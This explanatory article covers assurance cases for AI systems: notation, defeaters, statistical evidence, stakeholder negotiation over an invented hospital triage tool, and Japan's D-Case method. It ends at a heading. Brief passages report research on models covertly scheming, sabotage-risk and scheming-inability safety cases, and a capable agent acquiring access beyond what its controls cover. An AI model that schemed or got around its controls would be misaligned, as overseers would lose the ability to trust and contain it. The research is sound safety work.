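# Assurance cases in negotiations over whether an AI system is trustworthy

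## What an assurance case is, and who has to agree on it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Companies in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries have long written safety cases, often because a regulator would not let them operate without one. Researchers and companies now also write assurance cases for artificial intelligence, covering properties such as fairness as well as safety.

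People who build, approve or use an AI system, or are affected by its decisions, often disagree about whether it is trustworthy. An assurance case splits that broad judgement into smaller claims that they can examine one at a time. They may then come to agree, for the same reasons or different ones, though they could still be wrong.

### The parts of a case

The usual definition comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, a family of international standards for systems and software. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the volume that sets the vocabulary, defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that provides "a convincing and sound argument for a claim", given tangible evidence and a particular context. In logic, an argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if its premises are also true. The definition therefore combines two different tests,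 since soundness depends on the system but whether the argument convinces depends on its readers. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, cite an older, weaker ISO wording, which required only a reasoned artefact supporting the contention that a claim holds.

The top-level claim is the conclusion that the whole case is meant to support. ISO defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a property, the conditions, how long the claim holds and the uncertainty. For example, "The memory board fails fewer than 0.001 times a year" would qualify, but "The memory board is reliable" would not. For robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top-level claim specify the system and model versions, the tasks, the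 operating domain, the authority structure and the criteria for acceptable risk.

Sub-claims together support the top-level claim, and evidence such as test results, inspections, simulations and audits supports the sub-claims. The context records the system version, use, users and conditions that the claim covers. An assumption is a statement that the case relies on but includes no evidence for.

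The remaining part is the warrant, the stated reason why the evidence or sub-claims justify the claim above them. Authors can easily leave it out because it seems obvious to them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats this as the main danger, because claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them look like assurance even though nobody has examined the inference.

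*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses airliners to show that evidence alone cannot justify trust in a system. Catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. If testers know nothing else about a system, n hours without failure give only about an even chance of another n, so they would need roughly a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Authorities certify aircraft after far less testing because the way engineers designed and checked the software gives them reason, before testing starts, to expect few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident of this, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. That confidence has to come from an argument the authorities accept.

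### An example: sorting hospital referrals

Suppose that a hospital's cardiology clinic receives more referral letters than its doctors can read promptly. A company offers an AI tool that reads each letter and marks the patient "urgent" or "routine". The case for this invented tool might look like this:

- Top-level claim: version 2 of the tool is acceptably safe for sorting adult referrals to this hospital's cardiology clinic.
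  - Sub-claim 1: the tool marks at least 95% of urgent patients as urgent.
    - Evidence: a test on 4,000 past referrals. Two consultants had judged 400 of these patients urgent, and the tool marked 388 of the 400 urgent (97%).
  - Sub-claim 2: the tool works about equally well for every group of patients, with no group more than three percentage points below the overall rate.
    - Evidence: the same test, broken down by age, sex and need for an interpreter. Of the 40 urgent patients who needed an interpreter, the tool caught 39.
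  - Sub-claim 3: staff find the urgent patients whom the tool misses before the delay harms them.
    - Evidence: the log of an eight-week trial in which nurses read every "routine" letter within five working days, plus rotas and training records.

The warrant connecting the sub-claims to the top claim is roughly that the tool endangers patients only by marking an urgent case as routine, so the remaining harm is acceptable if such errors are rare, don't affect any group much more than others, and are caught in time. The context defines "acceptable" as no more urgent patients waiting too long than under the current manual sorting. The case also depends on the assumptions that next year's letters will resemble those in the test and that the two consultants judged urgency correctly.

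Comparing the tool with sorting by hand is one of several ways to argue that it is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this a comparative argument, one that infers safety from a system's being no worse than a baseline, and lists alternatives based on formal risk estimates, layers of controls or conformance to norms. A patient who thinks the present waiting list is dangerous could accept every figure above and still object to the baseline.

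### Two notations

Authors can write a case as plain prose, but many draw it as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal", a circle holds a reference to evidence, called a "solution", and a parallelogram holds a "strategy", which describes the inference from sub-claims to claim. Other symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications. Solid arrowheads show support and hollow ones show context. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) cautions that a diagram documents an argument but does not establish its truth. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the British firm Adelard, has only the three kinds of node in its name. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* permits leaving out the argument node where the approach is simple or the intended audience understands it well. GSN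 likewise allows a goal to rest directly on other goals with no strategy between them. These omissions can cause problems when the readers are not all engineers, because a patients' group may question a step that is obvious to a regulator's specialist. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* presents a simplified relative of GSN for a wider range of readers and authors. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies that approach to an AI-enabled simulation of UK airspace.

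### Defeaters and residual doubt

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a warrant or a piece of evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the conclusion that don't show it is false. Usage is not settled, and SCSC concedes that its standard uses these terms in two ways.

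The hospital case is open to both kinds of defeater. A trial log entry about an urgent patient who came to harm during a nine-day wait would rebut sub-claim 3. The interpreter figures are open to an undercutting defeater because they cover only 40 patients. Two more misses would have lowered that group's rate from 97.5% to 92.5% and made sub-claim 2 false. The warrant also fails to account for false alarms, even though a tool that marks too many patients urgent will lengthen the wait for everyone in the urgent queue.

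More evidence or a narrower claim can answer some defeaters. A residual doubt is a known doubt that remains and that someone must decide to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults, with good evidence that no more than two will occur on any expected mission. A third fault is still possible. The people making the case can estimate its likelihood and severity, and may then call the risk acceptable, but Bloomfield and Rushby insist that they make this judgement consciously and record it in the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most capable general-purpose models, adds a category for doubts about the world outside the developer's control, such as the conditions a model operates under after release.

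Bloomfield and Rushby consider an assurance case finished when its justification is "indefeasible", meaning that its authors and assessors are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This standard is demanding, and whether a case meets it depends on whose confidence counts, since a developer may well be confident before a patient is.

### From Toulmin to AI

The idea of a warrant comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* (1958) described how people justify claims in practice rather than in formal logic. Toulmin separated the claim, the grounds for it and the warrant that connects them. He added the backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably" and the conditions of rebuttal.

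Safety engineers arrived at similar structures while working on hazardous industrial plants. Bloomfield worked for Britain's nationalised electricity company on how to assess the shutdown software for the reactor at what became Sizewell B. With a colleague, Peter Froome, he helped develop the structured safety case there and then founded Adelard to apply it. Researchers at the University of York, influenced by Toulmin, created GSN in the early 1990s.

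People now also use assurance cases for AI because the older alternative fits it badly. Many safety standards assign a function a safety integrity level and then list the engineering measures for that level. Adler and Klaes point out that these lists assume explicitly programmed software. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, whereas machine-learning models for common classification tasks err between once in 10 and once in 1,000. Because no checklist can close a gap that large, they propose that developers argue, case by case, that their chosen measures suffice. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, extended the method from safety to goals such as fairness and explainability.

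Assurance cases can be difficult to apply to AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a case can only set out reasons that already exist in a system's design, and that a machine-learning system may lack the structure that would supply them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that traditional cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage changes, and that systems that act autonomously call all three assumptions into question.

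### The parties

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, approves, uses or is affected by the system. In the hospital example, the parties want different things from the same document.

| Party | In the example | What it wants from the case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that built the tool | To satisfy itself that the tool is safe, and to win approval and customers |
| Deploying organisation | The hospital | Grounds for relying on the tool in its own clinic, with its own staff |
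| Regulator | The medical devices authority | A basis for permission or refusal that it can defend later |
| External reviewer | A university team outside the company | Enough access to test the weak steps, and freedom to report what it finds |
| Users | Nurses and booking staff | To know where the tool fails and when to overrule it |
| Affected people | Patients and their families | To know what happens to those whom the tool misses, and a say in how many misses are tolerable |

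These differences affect what each party claims. Adler and Klaes note that a component supplier makes claims about the component's properties, a manufacturer claims acceptable safety for the intended use, and an operating company claims acceptable safety for the actual use. The company that built the referral tool could vouch for the 97% figure, but only the hospital can vouch that its nurses will read the routine letters next winter.

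The parties also read the case differently. Developers have to explore every aspect of it. Assessors, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, review that work rather than repeat it, perhaps with some "deep dives" into areas of particular interest. They should finish with a "sentencing statement" that gives their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the volume on the structure of cases, accepts that one system may have different cases for developers and for regulators. Separate cases suit each audience but can leave the parties with no common text to argue over.

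ISO defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so engineers need patients to help decide what "acceptable" means in the hospital case. Burr and Leslie argue that affected people must help build an ethical case for it to have moral legitimacy and not serve as "ethics washing".

### What the parties might agree on

Agreement on the conclusion means that the parties accept the same top-level claim, whatever their reasons. The company may accept that the referral tool is safe because of the test results, and the hospital because its nurses check the routine letters. Both sign, but a year later the hospital needs the nurses elsewhere and stops the checks. The hospital has lost its main reason for confidence, while the company sees no cause for concern. Their reasons differed from the start, and that difference now leads to a dispute.

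Agreement on the reasons means the parties also accept the same sub-claims and warrants. It takes longer to reach, but the parties then know in advance which changes should reopen the question. How firmly it commits them to the conclusion depends on the kind of argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that a reader who accepts the sub-claims and the warrant cannot consistently reject the claim they support. If the sub-claims only make the claim likely, two reasonable people can accept all of them and still disagree about whether they are enough.

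The parties can also agree on a procedure for deciding, which covers who decides, what evidence they use, what threshold it must meet, and what happens to any remaining objections. ISO calls whoever makes the decision the "approval authority". This is often the buyer in a sale, and may be a government body in a regulated field. A patients' group might think the tool unsafe and still accept the hospital board's right to try it for six months, if the board publishes the number of missed patients and stops the trial when that number exceeds an agreed limit.

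None of this makes the tool trustworthy. Suppose both consultants who judged the 4,000 test referrals tend to underrate chest pain in women. If the tool shares this error, the test will not reveal it, and every party can accept the same false premise in good faith. Their argument would then be convincing and valid but not sound. A group can also agree because its members all rely on one source of evidence or expected the answer before they began.

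In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, warned in 2009 that a safety case whose top goal assumes the aircraft is acceptably safe can become a "self-fulfilling prophesy" and create overconfidence when it should expose gaps in knowledge. Continued disagreement is also a poor guide to the facts. A patients' group could keep rejecting a referral tool even if it misses fewer urgent patients than the staff who used to sort the letters by hand.

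## How a shared argument turns a general dispute into specific ones

When a company calls its AI tool safe and a patients' group calls it dangerous, they may mean different things. The company may mean that the tool rarely errs on test data, while the group may mean that nobody should accept even one missed heart attack. If they work from a shared assurance case, each can point to the claim, figure or inference that it rejects. This gives them several smaller disputes, some of which evidence can settle, while others need a compromise or a decision by someone with authority.

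### What the parties can bargain over

Negotiators can work through a case roughly from the top down, because changing the top-level claim changes what everything below it has to show.

They start with the wording of that claim. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a hypothetical charity whose AI agent can read donor records and send emails. The agent passes 10,000 tests without leaking a donor's details. Someone could report this result as any of four claims: that no leak occurred in those tests, that the agent passed the test suite, that the system will not leak in use, or that it cannot leak. Each claim needs different evidence, and clean tests alone cannot establish that a leak is impossible. A developer seeking approval has reason to prefer the broader wordings, and a sceptical reviewer the narrower ones. They can often agree on a claim that specifies a rate, a period and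 a version number.

The hospital and the company next have to agree on the context in which the tool will be used. Makers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions in which they intend the system to work. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending this idea to all AI systems, because most audits of algorithms test general properties without considering the conditions of use. For the hospital's referral tool, the context would include the patients' ages, the format of the letters and the practices that send them. A narrower context makes the claim easier to support but the tool less useful. For example, if the company excludes handwritten letters, the hospital still needs someone to sort them.

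The parties have to decide which harms count before they can set a tolerable level of risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare safety cases for the most capable AI models with those in older industries, and criticise an influential proposal that counts only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A badly specified goal is a well-known hazard in AI, and they ask when it becomes serious enough to count and who decides. In the hospital, the parties might disagree over whether weeks of anxiety in the wrong queue count as harm or only physical injury does.

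The parties also need a rule for when the remaining risk is low enough. British safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the responsible organisation keeps reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This can be stricter than a fixed limit. A tool that misses 1 in 1,000 urgent patients meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it fails the British test if a cheap second check would halve the misses.

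The parties can also negotiate how to divide the argument into sub-claims. The company might divide it by component, into the model, the booking software and the nurses' checks. Patients might prefer to divide it by what happens to a person between the GP's letter and the first appointment. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that developers assess each subsystem separately and then argue that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome. The second step is necessary because, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, hazards can arise from interactions even when no component has failed. For example, the referral tool could label every letter correctly and the booking software could work as designed, but if the software collects new labels only on weekday mornings, an urgent patient referred on Friday evening will wait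 until Monday.

When the parties discuss whether the evidence is enough, they have to consider its kind as well as its amount. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, asks two questions about any report that no harm occurred: how thoroughly did the investigators look for harm, and how many patients did they study and for how long? Feakins and colleagues would also ask how the system was developed, since for AI, as for aircraft, tests before release are only one part of the argument. A hospital could therefore ask how the company chose its training data, even if the test results are excellent.

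Finally, the parties decide which remaining doubts to accept. Feakins and colleagues assign this decision to a "risk owner", who either accepts the risk or spends more on reducing it, and they expect developers to document everything they did to address it. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer may then accept the remaining risk. In the hospital, the board would be the risk owner, but patients would bear the risk, so the patients have reason to bargain for conditions, such as an expiry date for the approval.

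### The hospital negotiation in numbers

Suppose the company now offers version 3 of its referral tool with a much stronger claim, that the tool marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent patients as routine. As evidence, it presents 1,000 past referrals that two consultants had judged urgent. The tool marked all of them urgent too. About 2,000 of the 20,000 letters the clinic receives each year are urgent.

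The hospital's statistician replies that this evidence is too weak for the claim. If the tool misses a share *p* of urgent patients and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact formula, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley on whether everything is all right if nothing has gone wrong.

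If the tool misses none of 1,000 urgent cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3 in 1,000, three times the rate the company claims. A tool with that miss rate would get through such a test without a miss about 5% of the time, and one that missed 1 in 1,000 would do so 37% of the time. To support its claim, the company needs about 3,000 urgent cases with no miss.

| Urgent cases tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Letters to read, if one in ten is urgent | Chance that a tool missing 1 in 2,000 gets through without a miss |
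|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 61% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The company can weaken its claim to "fewer than 3 in 1,000", or it can pay consultants to read another 20,000 letters. It might also object that the test is harsh, because a tool that misses only 1 in 2,000, twice as good as the company claims, would still miss at least one case in a 3,000-case test 78% of the time. A single miss would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the company would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further misses. The parties should agree in advance what happens after a miss, because continuing to test until the figures look good weakens the guarantee.

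*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises a related objection, that the rule of three is pessimistic and can distort comparisons between options. Suppose an audit of 1,000 urgent letters sorted by hand found two that staff had marked routine. Comparing the staff's observed rate of 2 in 1,000 with the tool's upper bound of 3 in 1,000 would make the staff look better, but the staff's own upper bound is about 6 in 1,000. The tool did better whether the comparison uses observed rates for both or upper bounds for both.

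The patients' group is more concerned with where the letters came from than with the sample size, so this is a dispute about context. The company collected the letters at three large teaching hospitals, whereas this clinic serves a rural area and many of its patients need an interpreter. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) describes a similar risk, in which a system trained on patients in London systematically misclassifies some patients at a hospital in Tokyo. If one in ten of this clinic's urgent patients is of a kind missing from the test, and the tool misses one in twenty of them, it misses at least 5 in every 1,000 urgent patients overall. Testing the tool on another 100,000 letters from the teaching hospitals would not reveal this problem.

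The parties could test the tool on letters from this clinic instead. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires tests to cover all the essential scenarios in the intended domain, though nobody can list every situation. Covering small groups takes many letters. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If one urgent patient in ten needs an interpreter, then 1,000 urgent cases include only about 100 such patients, which supports a miss rate of no more than 3 in 100. Supporting 1 in 1,000 for this group would take about 300,000 letters, or 15 years of the clinic's post. The parties might do better to agree that a nurse will read these patients' letters on the day they arrive.

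Even if everyone agreed that the tool misses 1 in 1,000 urgent patients, they could still disagree about whether that is tolerable at this clinic, where it means about two people a year. The hospital may think two is a good result, while the patients' group may object to any miss that a human reader would have caught. This is a dispute about values. Kaas and Habli separate the value judgement of what threshold is "safe enough" from the factual question of whether a system meets it. Their example is a lift whose cables are a hundred times stronger than any load requires. Engineers can measure the cables' strength, but someone who thinks they should be a thousand times stronger disagrees with the engineers about the requirement.

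More testing can settle the dispute about sample size if the new cases are independent. Several letters about one patient, for example, provide less evidence than the same number about different people. Testing can also settle much of the dispute about context if the letters come from this clinic, but next year's letters may differ, so the hospital would have to keep checking. Tests cannot determine how many missed patients are tolerable, though they can change what people are willing to accept, for instance by showing that staff miss more patients than anyone had thought.

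The distinction also affects how the parties should compromise. If the hospital proposes a limit of 1 in 1,000 and the patients propose 1 in 3,000, they can reasonably meet at 1 in 2,000. But if the company offers 1,000 test cases and the statistician asks for 3,000, meeting at 2,000 gives a bound of 1.5 in 1,000, which still does not support the claim.

However, the line between fact and value is not perfectly clear. Kaas and Habli acknowledge that one person may judge evidence sufficient for a threshold while another judges the same evidence insufficient. Choosing a 95% confidence level is a judgment of this kind. A patient who wants 99% confidence would ask for about 4,600 cases rather than 3,000, and no calculation can prove her wrong, because her choice depends on how bad she thinks it would be to approve a tool that fails the standard.

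### Writing for readers with different expertise

These disputes can only come to light if each party understands the case well enough to question it. Kaas and Habli propose that developers follow the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice observed that people who talk for a shared purpose expect certain things of each other, which he set out as four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
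- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Kaas and Habli consider relevance the most important, and what is relevant depends on what the listener already knows. They imagine a system that predicts when a hospital patient is ready to come off a ventilator. One developer might tell another that the system is safe to use because its AUC-ROC is 0.94. This score is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready above one who is not. The other developer may need no further explanation, but a clinician also needs the warrant, including what the score measures and how it bears on patients' safety.

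Several invented conversations show the maxims in use. In one, a regulator asks why the system uses ethnicity, gender and age. The developer answers that these features have almost no influence on the predictions. When the regulator asks whether a version without them performs differently, the developer admits that the company has not built one, and adds that leaving them out might not remove the bias. The regulator now has a specific gap to ask about, which would have been hard to find in a long technical report.

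A conversation with a patient is a less convincing model. The patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will be right. The clinician answers that the system only assists her, that its output matches her clinical judgement and that she is confident in it. Kaas and Habli judge this answer sufficient for someone without technical training, but it includes no error rate and nothing the patient could check or dispute. They consider an exchange good if it efficiently persuades the listener of a safety claim, which they assume is true. In a negotiation, the truth of the claim is in dispute, so a better measure would be whether the listener can find any weak step in the argument. Kaas and Habli also offer no evidence from real readers.

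The maxims leave a lot to judgement. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies them to language models, notes that their content is not fully fixed because they work differently in different contexts. The maxims also assume a common purpose, but a company may want approval and a patients' group may want to find faults. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) recommends the same maxims for deliberation, in which each side gives the other reasons. Deliberation suits a negotiation better because listeners can say what is relevant to them.

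In the hospital, a short statement for nurses and patients might read: "The tool missed none of 1,000 urgent letters in a test. It could still miss up to 3 in 1,000, or about six of our patients a year. The test letters came from other hospitals." The statement includes the facts behind all three disputes but leaves out the formula, which the statistician can find in the full case.

### Accepting the parts and rejecting the whole

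Parties can accept every sub-claim and still reject the warrant that joins them. Suppose the regulator agrees that the tool rarely misses urgent patients, that it works equally well for all groups and that nurses caught the remaining misses during a trial. The company concludes that the hospital has two good safeguards, but the regulator replies that they are not independent. Nurses who find one miss in several months of reading will probably start to skim, so a better tool may weaken the check on it. The shared argument has narrowed their dispute to whether the safeguards are independent, and they can design a study to resolve it, perhaps by slipping known urgent letters into the routine pile.

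People can dispute a warrant, the reasoning that links evidence to a claim, only if someone has written it down. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework that claims an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. A reader who doubts the claim cannot tell whether to challenge the tests or the inference from them.

The author's choice of sub-claims can also hide an issue, as when the original hospital case left out false alarms. A tool that marked every letter urgent would pass the company's test because it would never miss anyone. Without a sub-claim about false alarms, the parties may discuss the miss rate for months and never consider this problem. Other harms lie outside the document. For example, the hospital might have paid for the tool with money it would otherwise have spent on reaching patients whose GPs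 never write a letter, and those patients appear in none of the company's figures.

Experts disagree about how serious this problem is. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. He says that writing cases made him notice that a model's faults might be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. The article also warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may reason towards the answer they want. Both can happen at once, since an author can think clearly about the sub-claims she chose. One precaution is to ask the other parties what could go wrong before showing them the company's diagram.

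Agreement on the structure need not lead to agreement on the conclusion. The hospital and the patients' group might agree that the case covers the right questions in the right order, but disagree about how much risk is tolerable or how much confidence to place in the same evidence. Splitting the question can also make a settlement harder. A patients' group that would have accepted a six-month trial on trust may have five specific objections after reading the case. But it can now trade some of them, for example by accepting the miss rate in return for faster checks by nurses.

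### When the system itself is hard to define

All this assumes that the parties can state what the system is, where it will operate and what would count as harm. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) questions whether they can do so for very capable AI. Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, says engineers normally start by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world that they count as the system, usually the parts that the designer controls. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody addresses some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things they can't control. The engineers then fix the operating conditions and a definition of harm. Long argues that anyone who tries this with an advanced AI system immediately meets unsolved scientific problems. He identifies these with the problems of agent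 foundations, a theoretical field that studies, among other things, what an agent is and how to separate it from its environment.

Other work supports parts of the objection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little practical guidance on where to draw the boundary of a system assembled from several vendors' parts, as frontier AI often is. Kaas and Habli observe that developers increasingly build general-purpose systems with no particular use in mind, which leaves the operating conditions unspecified. Harm is no easier to define, as the dispute over whether only catastrophes count shows. In one real case, Google DeepMind argued that its models could not scheme successfully, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the argument did not define a target deployment system or its boundary, so it was unclear what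 the case was assuring.

The best reply is to make a claim about one particular deployment rather than the model in general. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that a case state what is inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change while the claim is in force. In its example, the company RobotCorp uses a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp assures the agent in its own configuration and treats the supplied model as part of the environment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* also ties confidence to a specific role, such as advising or planning. Parties can negotiate over such a description without a general theory of agents, just as the hospital can discuss a referral tool without defining intelligence.

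Developers have also written such an argument about a capable model in real use. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The 60-page report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. It examines nine representative ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman found that working on a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

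The reply is strongest when the boundary will hold. RobotCorp's case does not assure the model it relies on, so the argument depends on permissions and monitoring that the model cannot get around. A sceptic would doubt that such controls exist for a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that can write software and use the internet might acquire tools or access that nobody listed in the case, and the case would then no longer describe the system accurately. Long's objection becomes a dispute about a specific sub-claim, that the controls will contain this model.

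The parties can at least agree on when the case stops applying. The external review of DeepMind's case recommends setting explicit limits based on model version, deployment context and capability thresholds. If the developer cannot propose limits the regulator can check, the regulator has a specific reason to refuse permission or to restrict the system to uses where both can state those limits.

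## Building consensus and recording it: the Japanese open systems dependability method

Limits like these help only if someone notices when a system exceeds them and brings the parties back together. Engineers in Japan have developed a method for this, in which the parties argue through an assurance case together, record who accepted which part, and reopen the agreement when the system or its surroundings change. The main purpose of the case is agreement among the stakeholders, whereas developers elsewhere usually write a safety case to convince a regulator.

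### Agreements about changing systems

The method grew out of DEOS, a research project on dependability that the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) began in 2006. A dependable system is, roughly, one that provides its service when people need it. The engineers had in mind the large computer systems behind banks, railways and telephone networks. In *Database system and control method therefor*, a patent for one of the project's tools, Yokote and Tatsumi (2015) explain that nobody can write a complete specification for such a system before building it. The people involved therefore understand its requirements differently, and the requirements also change.

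The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) took up these ideas in its 2018 international standard, *Open systems dependability*. It defines an open system as one whose boundaries, functions and structure change over time, and which different people describe differently. Such a system may contain "black box" components, which users cannot see inside or control. The hospital's referral tool fits this description well because the company updates the model, GPs change the layout of their letters, and the booking software comes from another supplier.

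The IEC assumes that no single stakeholder fully understands an open system or its risks. Any agreement about such a system is "always a provisional snapshot in need of continuous updating". No text can cover everything that might happen, so besides keeping to the agreement, the parties need enough common understanding to act sensibly when something unforeseen occurs.

The standard groups the work under four headings: consensus building, accountability achievement, failure response and change accommodation. Consensus building begins with a "frame of reference", a set of conventions for writing and reading documents about the system. In the hospital, an agreement about urgent patients would be useful only if GPs and the company meant the same thing by "urgent". The parties then work towards a common understanding and explicit agreements.

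Accountability means being answerable to governing bodies, legal authorities and stakeholders, including society in general, for one's decisions. In practice, the parties spell out what happens if someone fails to keep a term of the agreement, and who must then provide a remedy. The IEC expects this to give people a reason to keep their promises. Its template for a dependability case, an assurance case about dependability, includes a separate argument for each of the four headings, so the case covers how the parties reached agreement as well as how the system behaves.

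The standard defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to take every party's views into account. This does not require unanimity, so one unhappy consultant would probably not prevent consensus on the referral tool. A patients' group might, but only if the others regard it as an important part of those interests, and the definition does not specify who decides this.

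### Connecting the case to the running system

The project's form of assurance case is the D-Case, which JST's *DEOS Project Glossary* defines as a "method and tool for stakeholders' agreement". It is a GSN diagram with some additional kinds of node. *Consensus Building and In-operation Assurance for Service Dependability* (Matsuno and Yamamoto, 2012) describes two of them. An external node links to the D-Case of another system that this one relies on. A monitoring node holds evidence that the system produces while it runs.

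One example of monitoring concerns a computer task that might use too much of the processor. The stakeholders agree on the task, the resource and a limit of 50%. From these three values, software generates a program that measures the task's processor use and restricts it whenever it exceeds the limit. Operators used to write such programs by hand. According to JST (2013), generating them automatically guarantees that they run as the stakeholders agreed.

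A monitoring node in the hospital's case could track how long "routine" letters wait for a nurse to read them, with a limit of five working days. If the hospital then moved its nurses to other work, the wait would grow and the company would find out as well. But monitoring works only for things that someone has thought to measure, so no node in this case would reveal that both consultants underrate chest pain in women.

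Matsuno and Yamamoto also track the state of each requirement. A requirement is first "elicited" from a stakeholder and may conflict with another stakeholder's. Once the parties accept it, it is "agreed", and once the system meets it in normal use, it is "ordinarily operated". If the system stops meeting it, the requirement is "deviated". A successful repair returns it to ordinary operation. If the planned response doesn't work, or if the parties' aims or circumstances have changed, the requirement goes back to the start and the parties negotiate again. A board of stakeholder representatives manages the process.

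### The agreement database

To reopen an agreement sensibly, the parties need to know what they agreed and why. DEOS therefore includes an agreement description database (D-ADD). JST's *Concept of DEOS* calls for a database that stores both the agreement and how the parties reached it.

Yokote and Tatsumi designed theirs to solve a practical problem. When stakeholders had to accept a whole D-Case at once, agreement took longer and longer as the diagram grew. Their database lets people agree on a single node, a group of nodes or the entire case. Applied to the hospital, the procedure would run as follows:

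1. A change or a failure raises an issue. For example, the hospital wants to free some of its nurses for other work and asks to reduce their checks on routine letters. The database opens a record that links the topic, the meeting and the participants.
2. Participants enter their statements and attach them to claims in the case, along with any supporting documents. The format follows Toulmin's model of argument.
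3. Others enter claims that support or dispute these. A critic can also build a rival D-Case and link it to the original as a dispute.
4. Each participant records "agree", "disagree" or "abstain". The database links these responses to the exact version under discussion.
5. Software follows what happens next. Monitoring nodes check the running system, and rules check the work around it. A rule might say that a promised function must exist by a certain date, and a missed date then triggers some action.
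6. If the system deviates from what the parties agreed, the software retrieves the relevant part of the record, including the earlier discussion. The parties start again from there.

The patent illustrates the fourth step with three stakeholders who all accept a D-Case. Someone then modifies it, and only two of them accept the new version. For the hospital, the equivalent record might look like this:

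| Version of the claim | Company | Hospital | Patients' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: nurses read every routine letter within five working days | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| November: nurses read one routine letter in five | Agree | Agree | Disagree |

The hospital can no longer tell the public that patients support its system just because they supported it in March. But the record does not determine whether the change can go ahead with two acceptances out of three. The parties have to agree on that rule beforehand or give someone the authority to decide.

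The same database can supply text for contracts, such as a service-level agreement, which sets out what a provider must provide to its customer. It also keeps every revision and controls who can see which parts, including after people change departments. Yokote and Tatsumi suggest that the system could also be used for shareholders' meetings or a school's student council, since the basic record isn't specific to computers.

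### A trial on medical data

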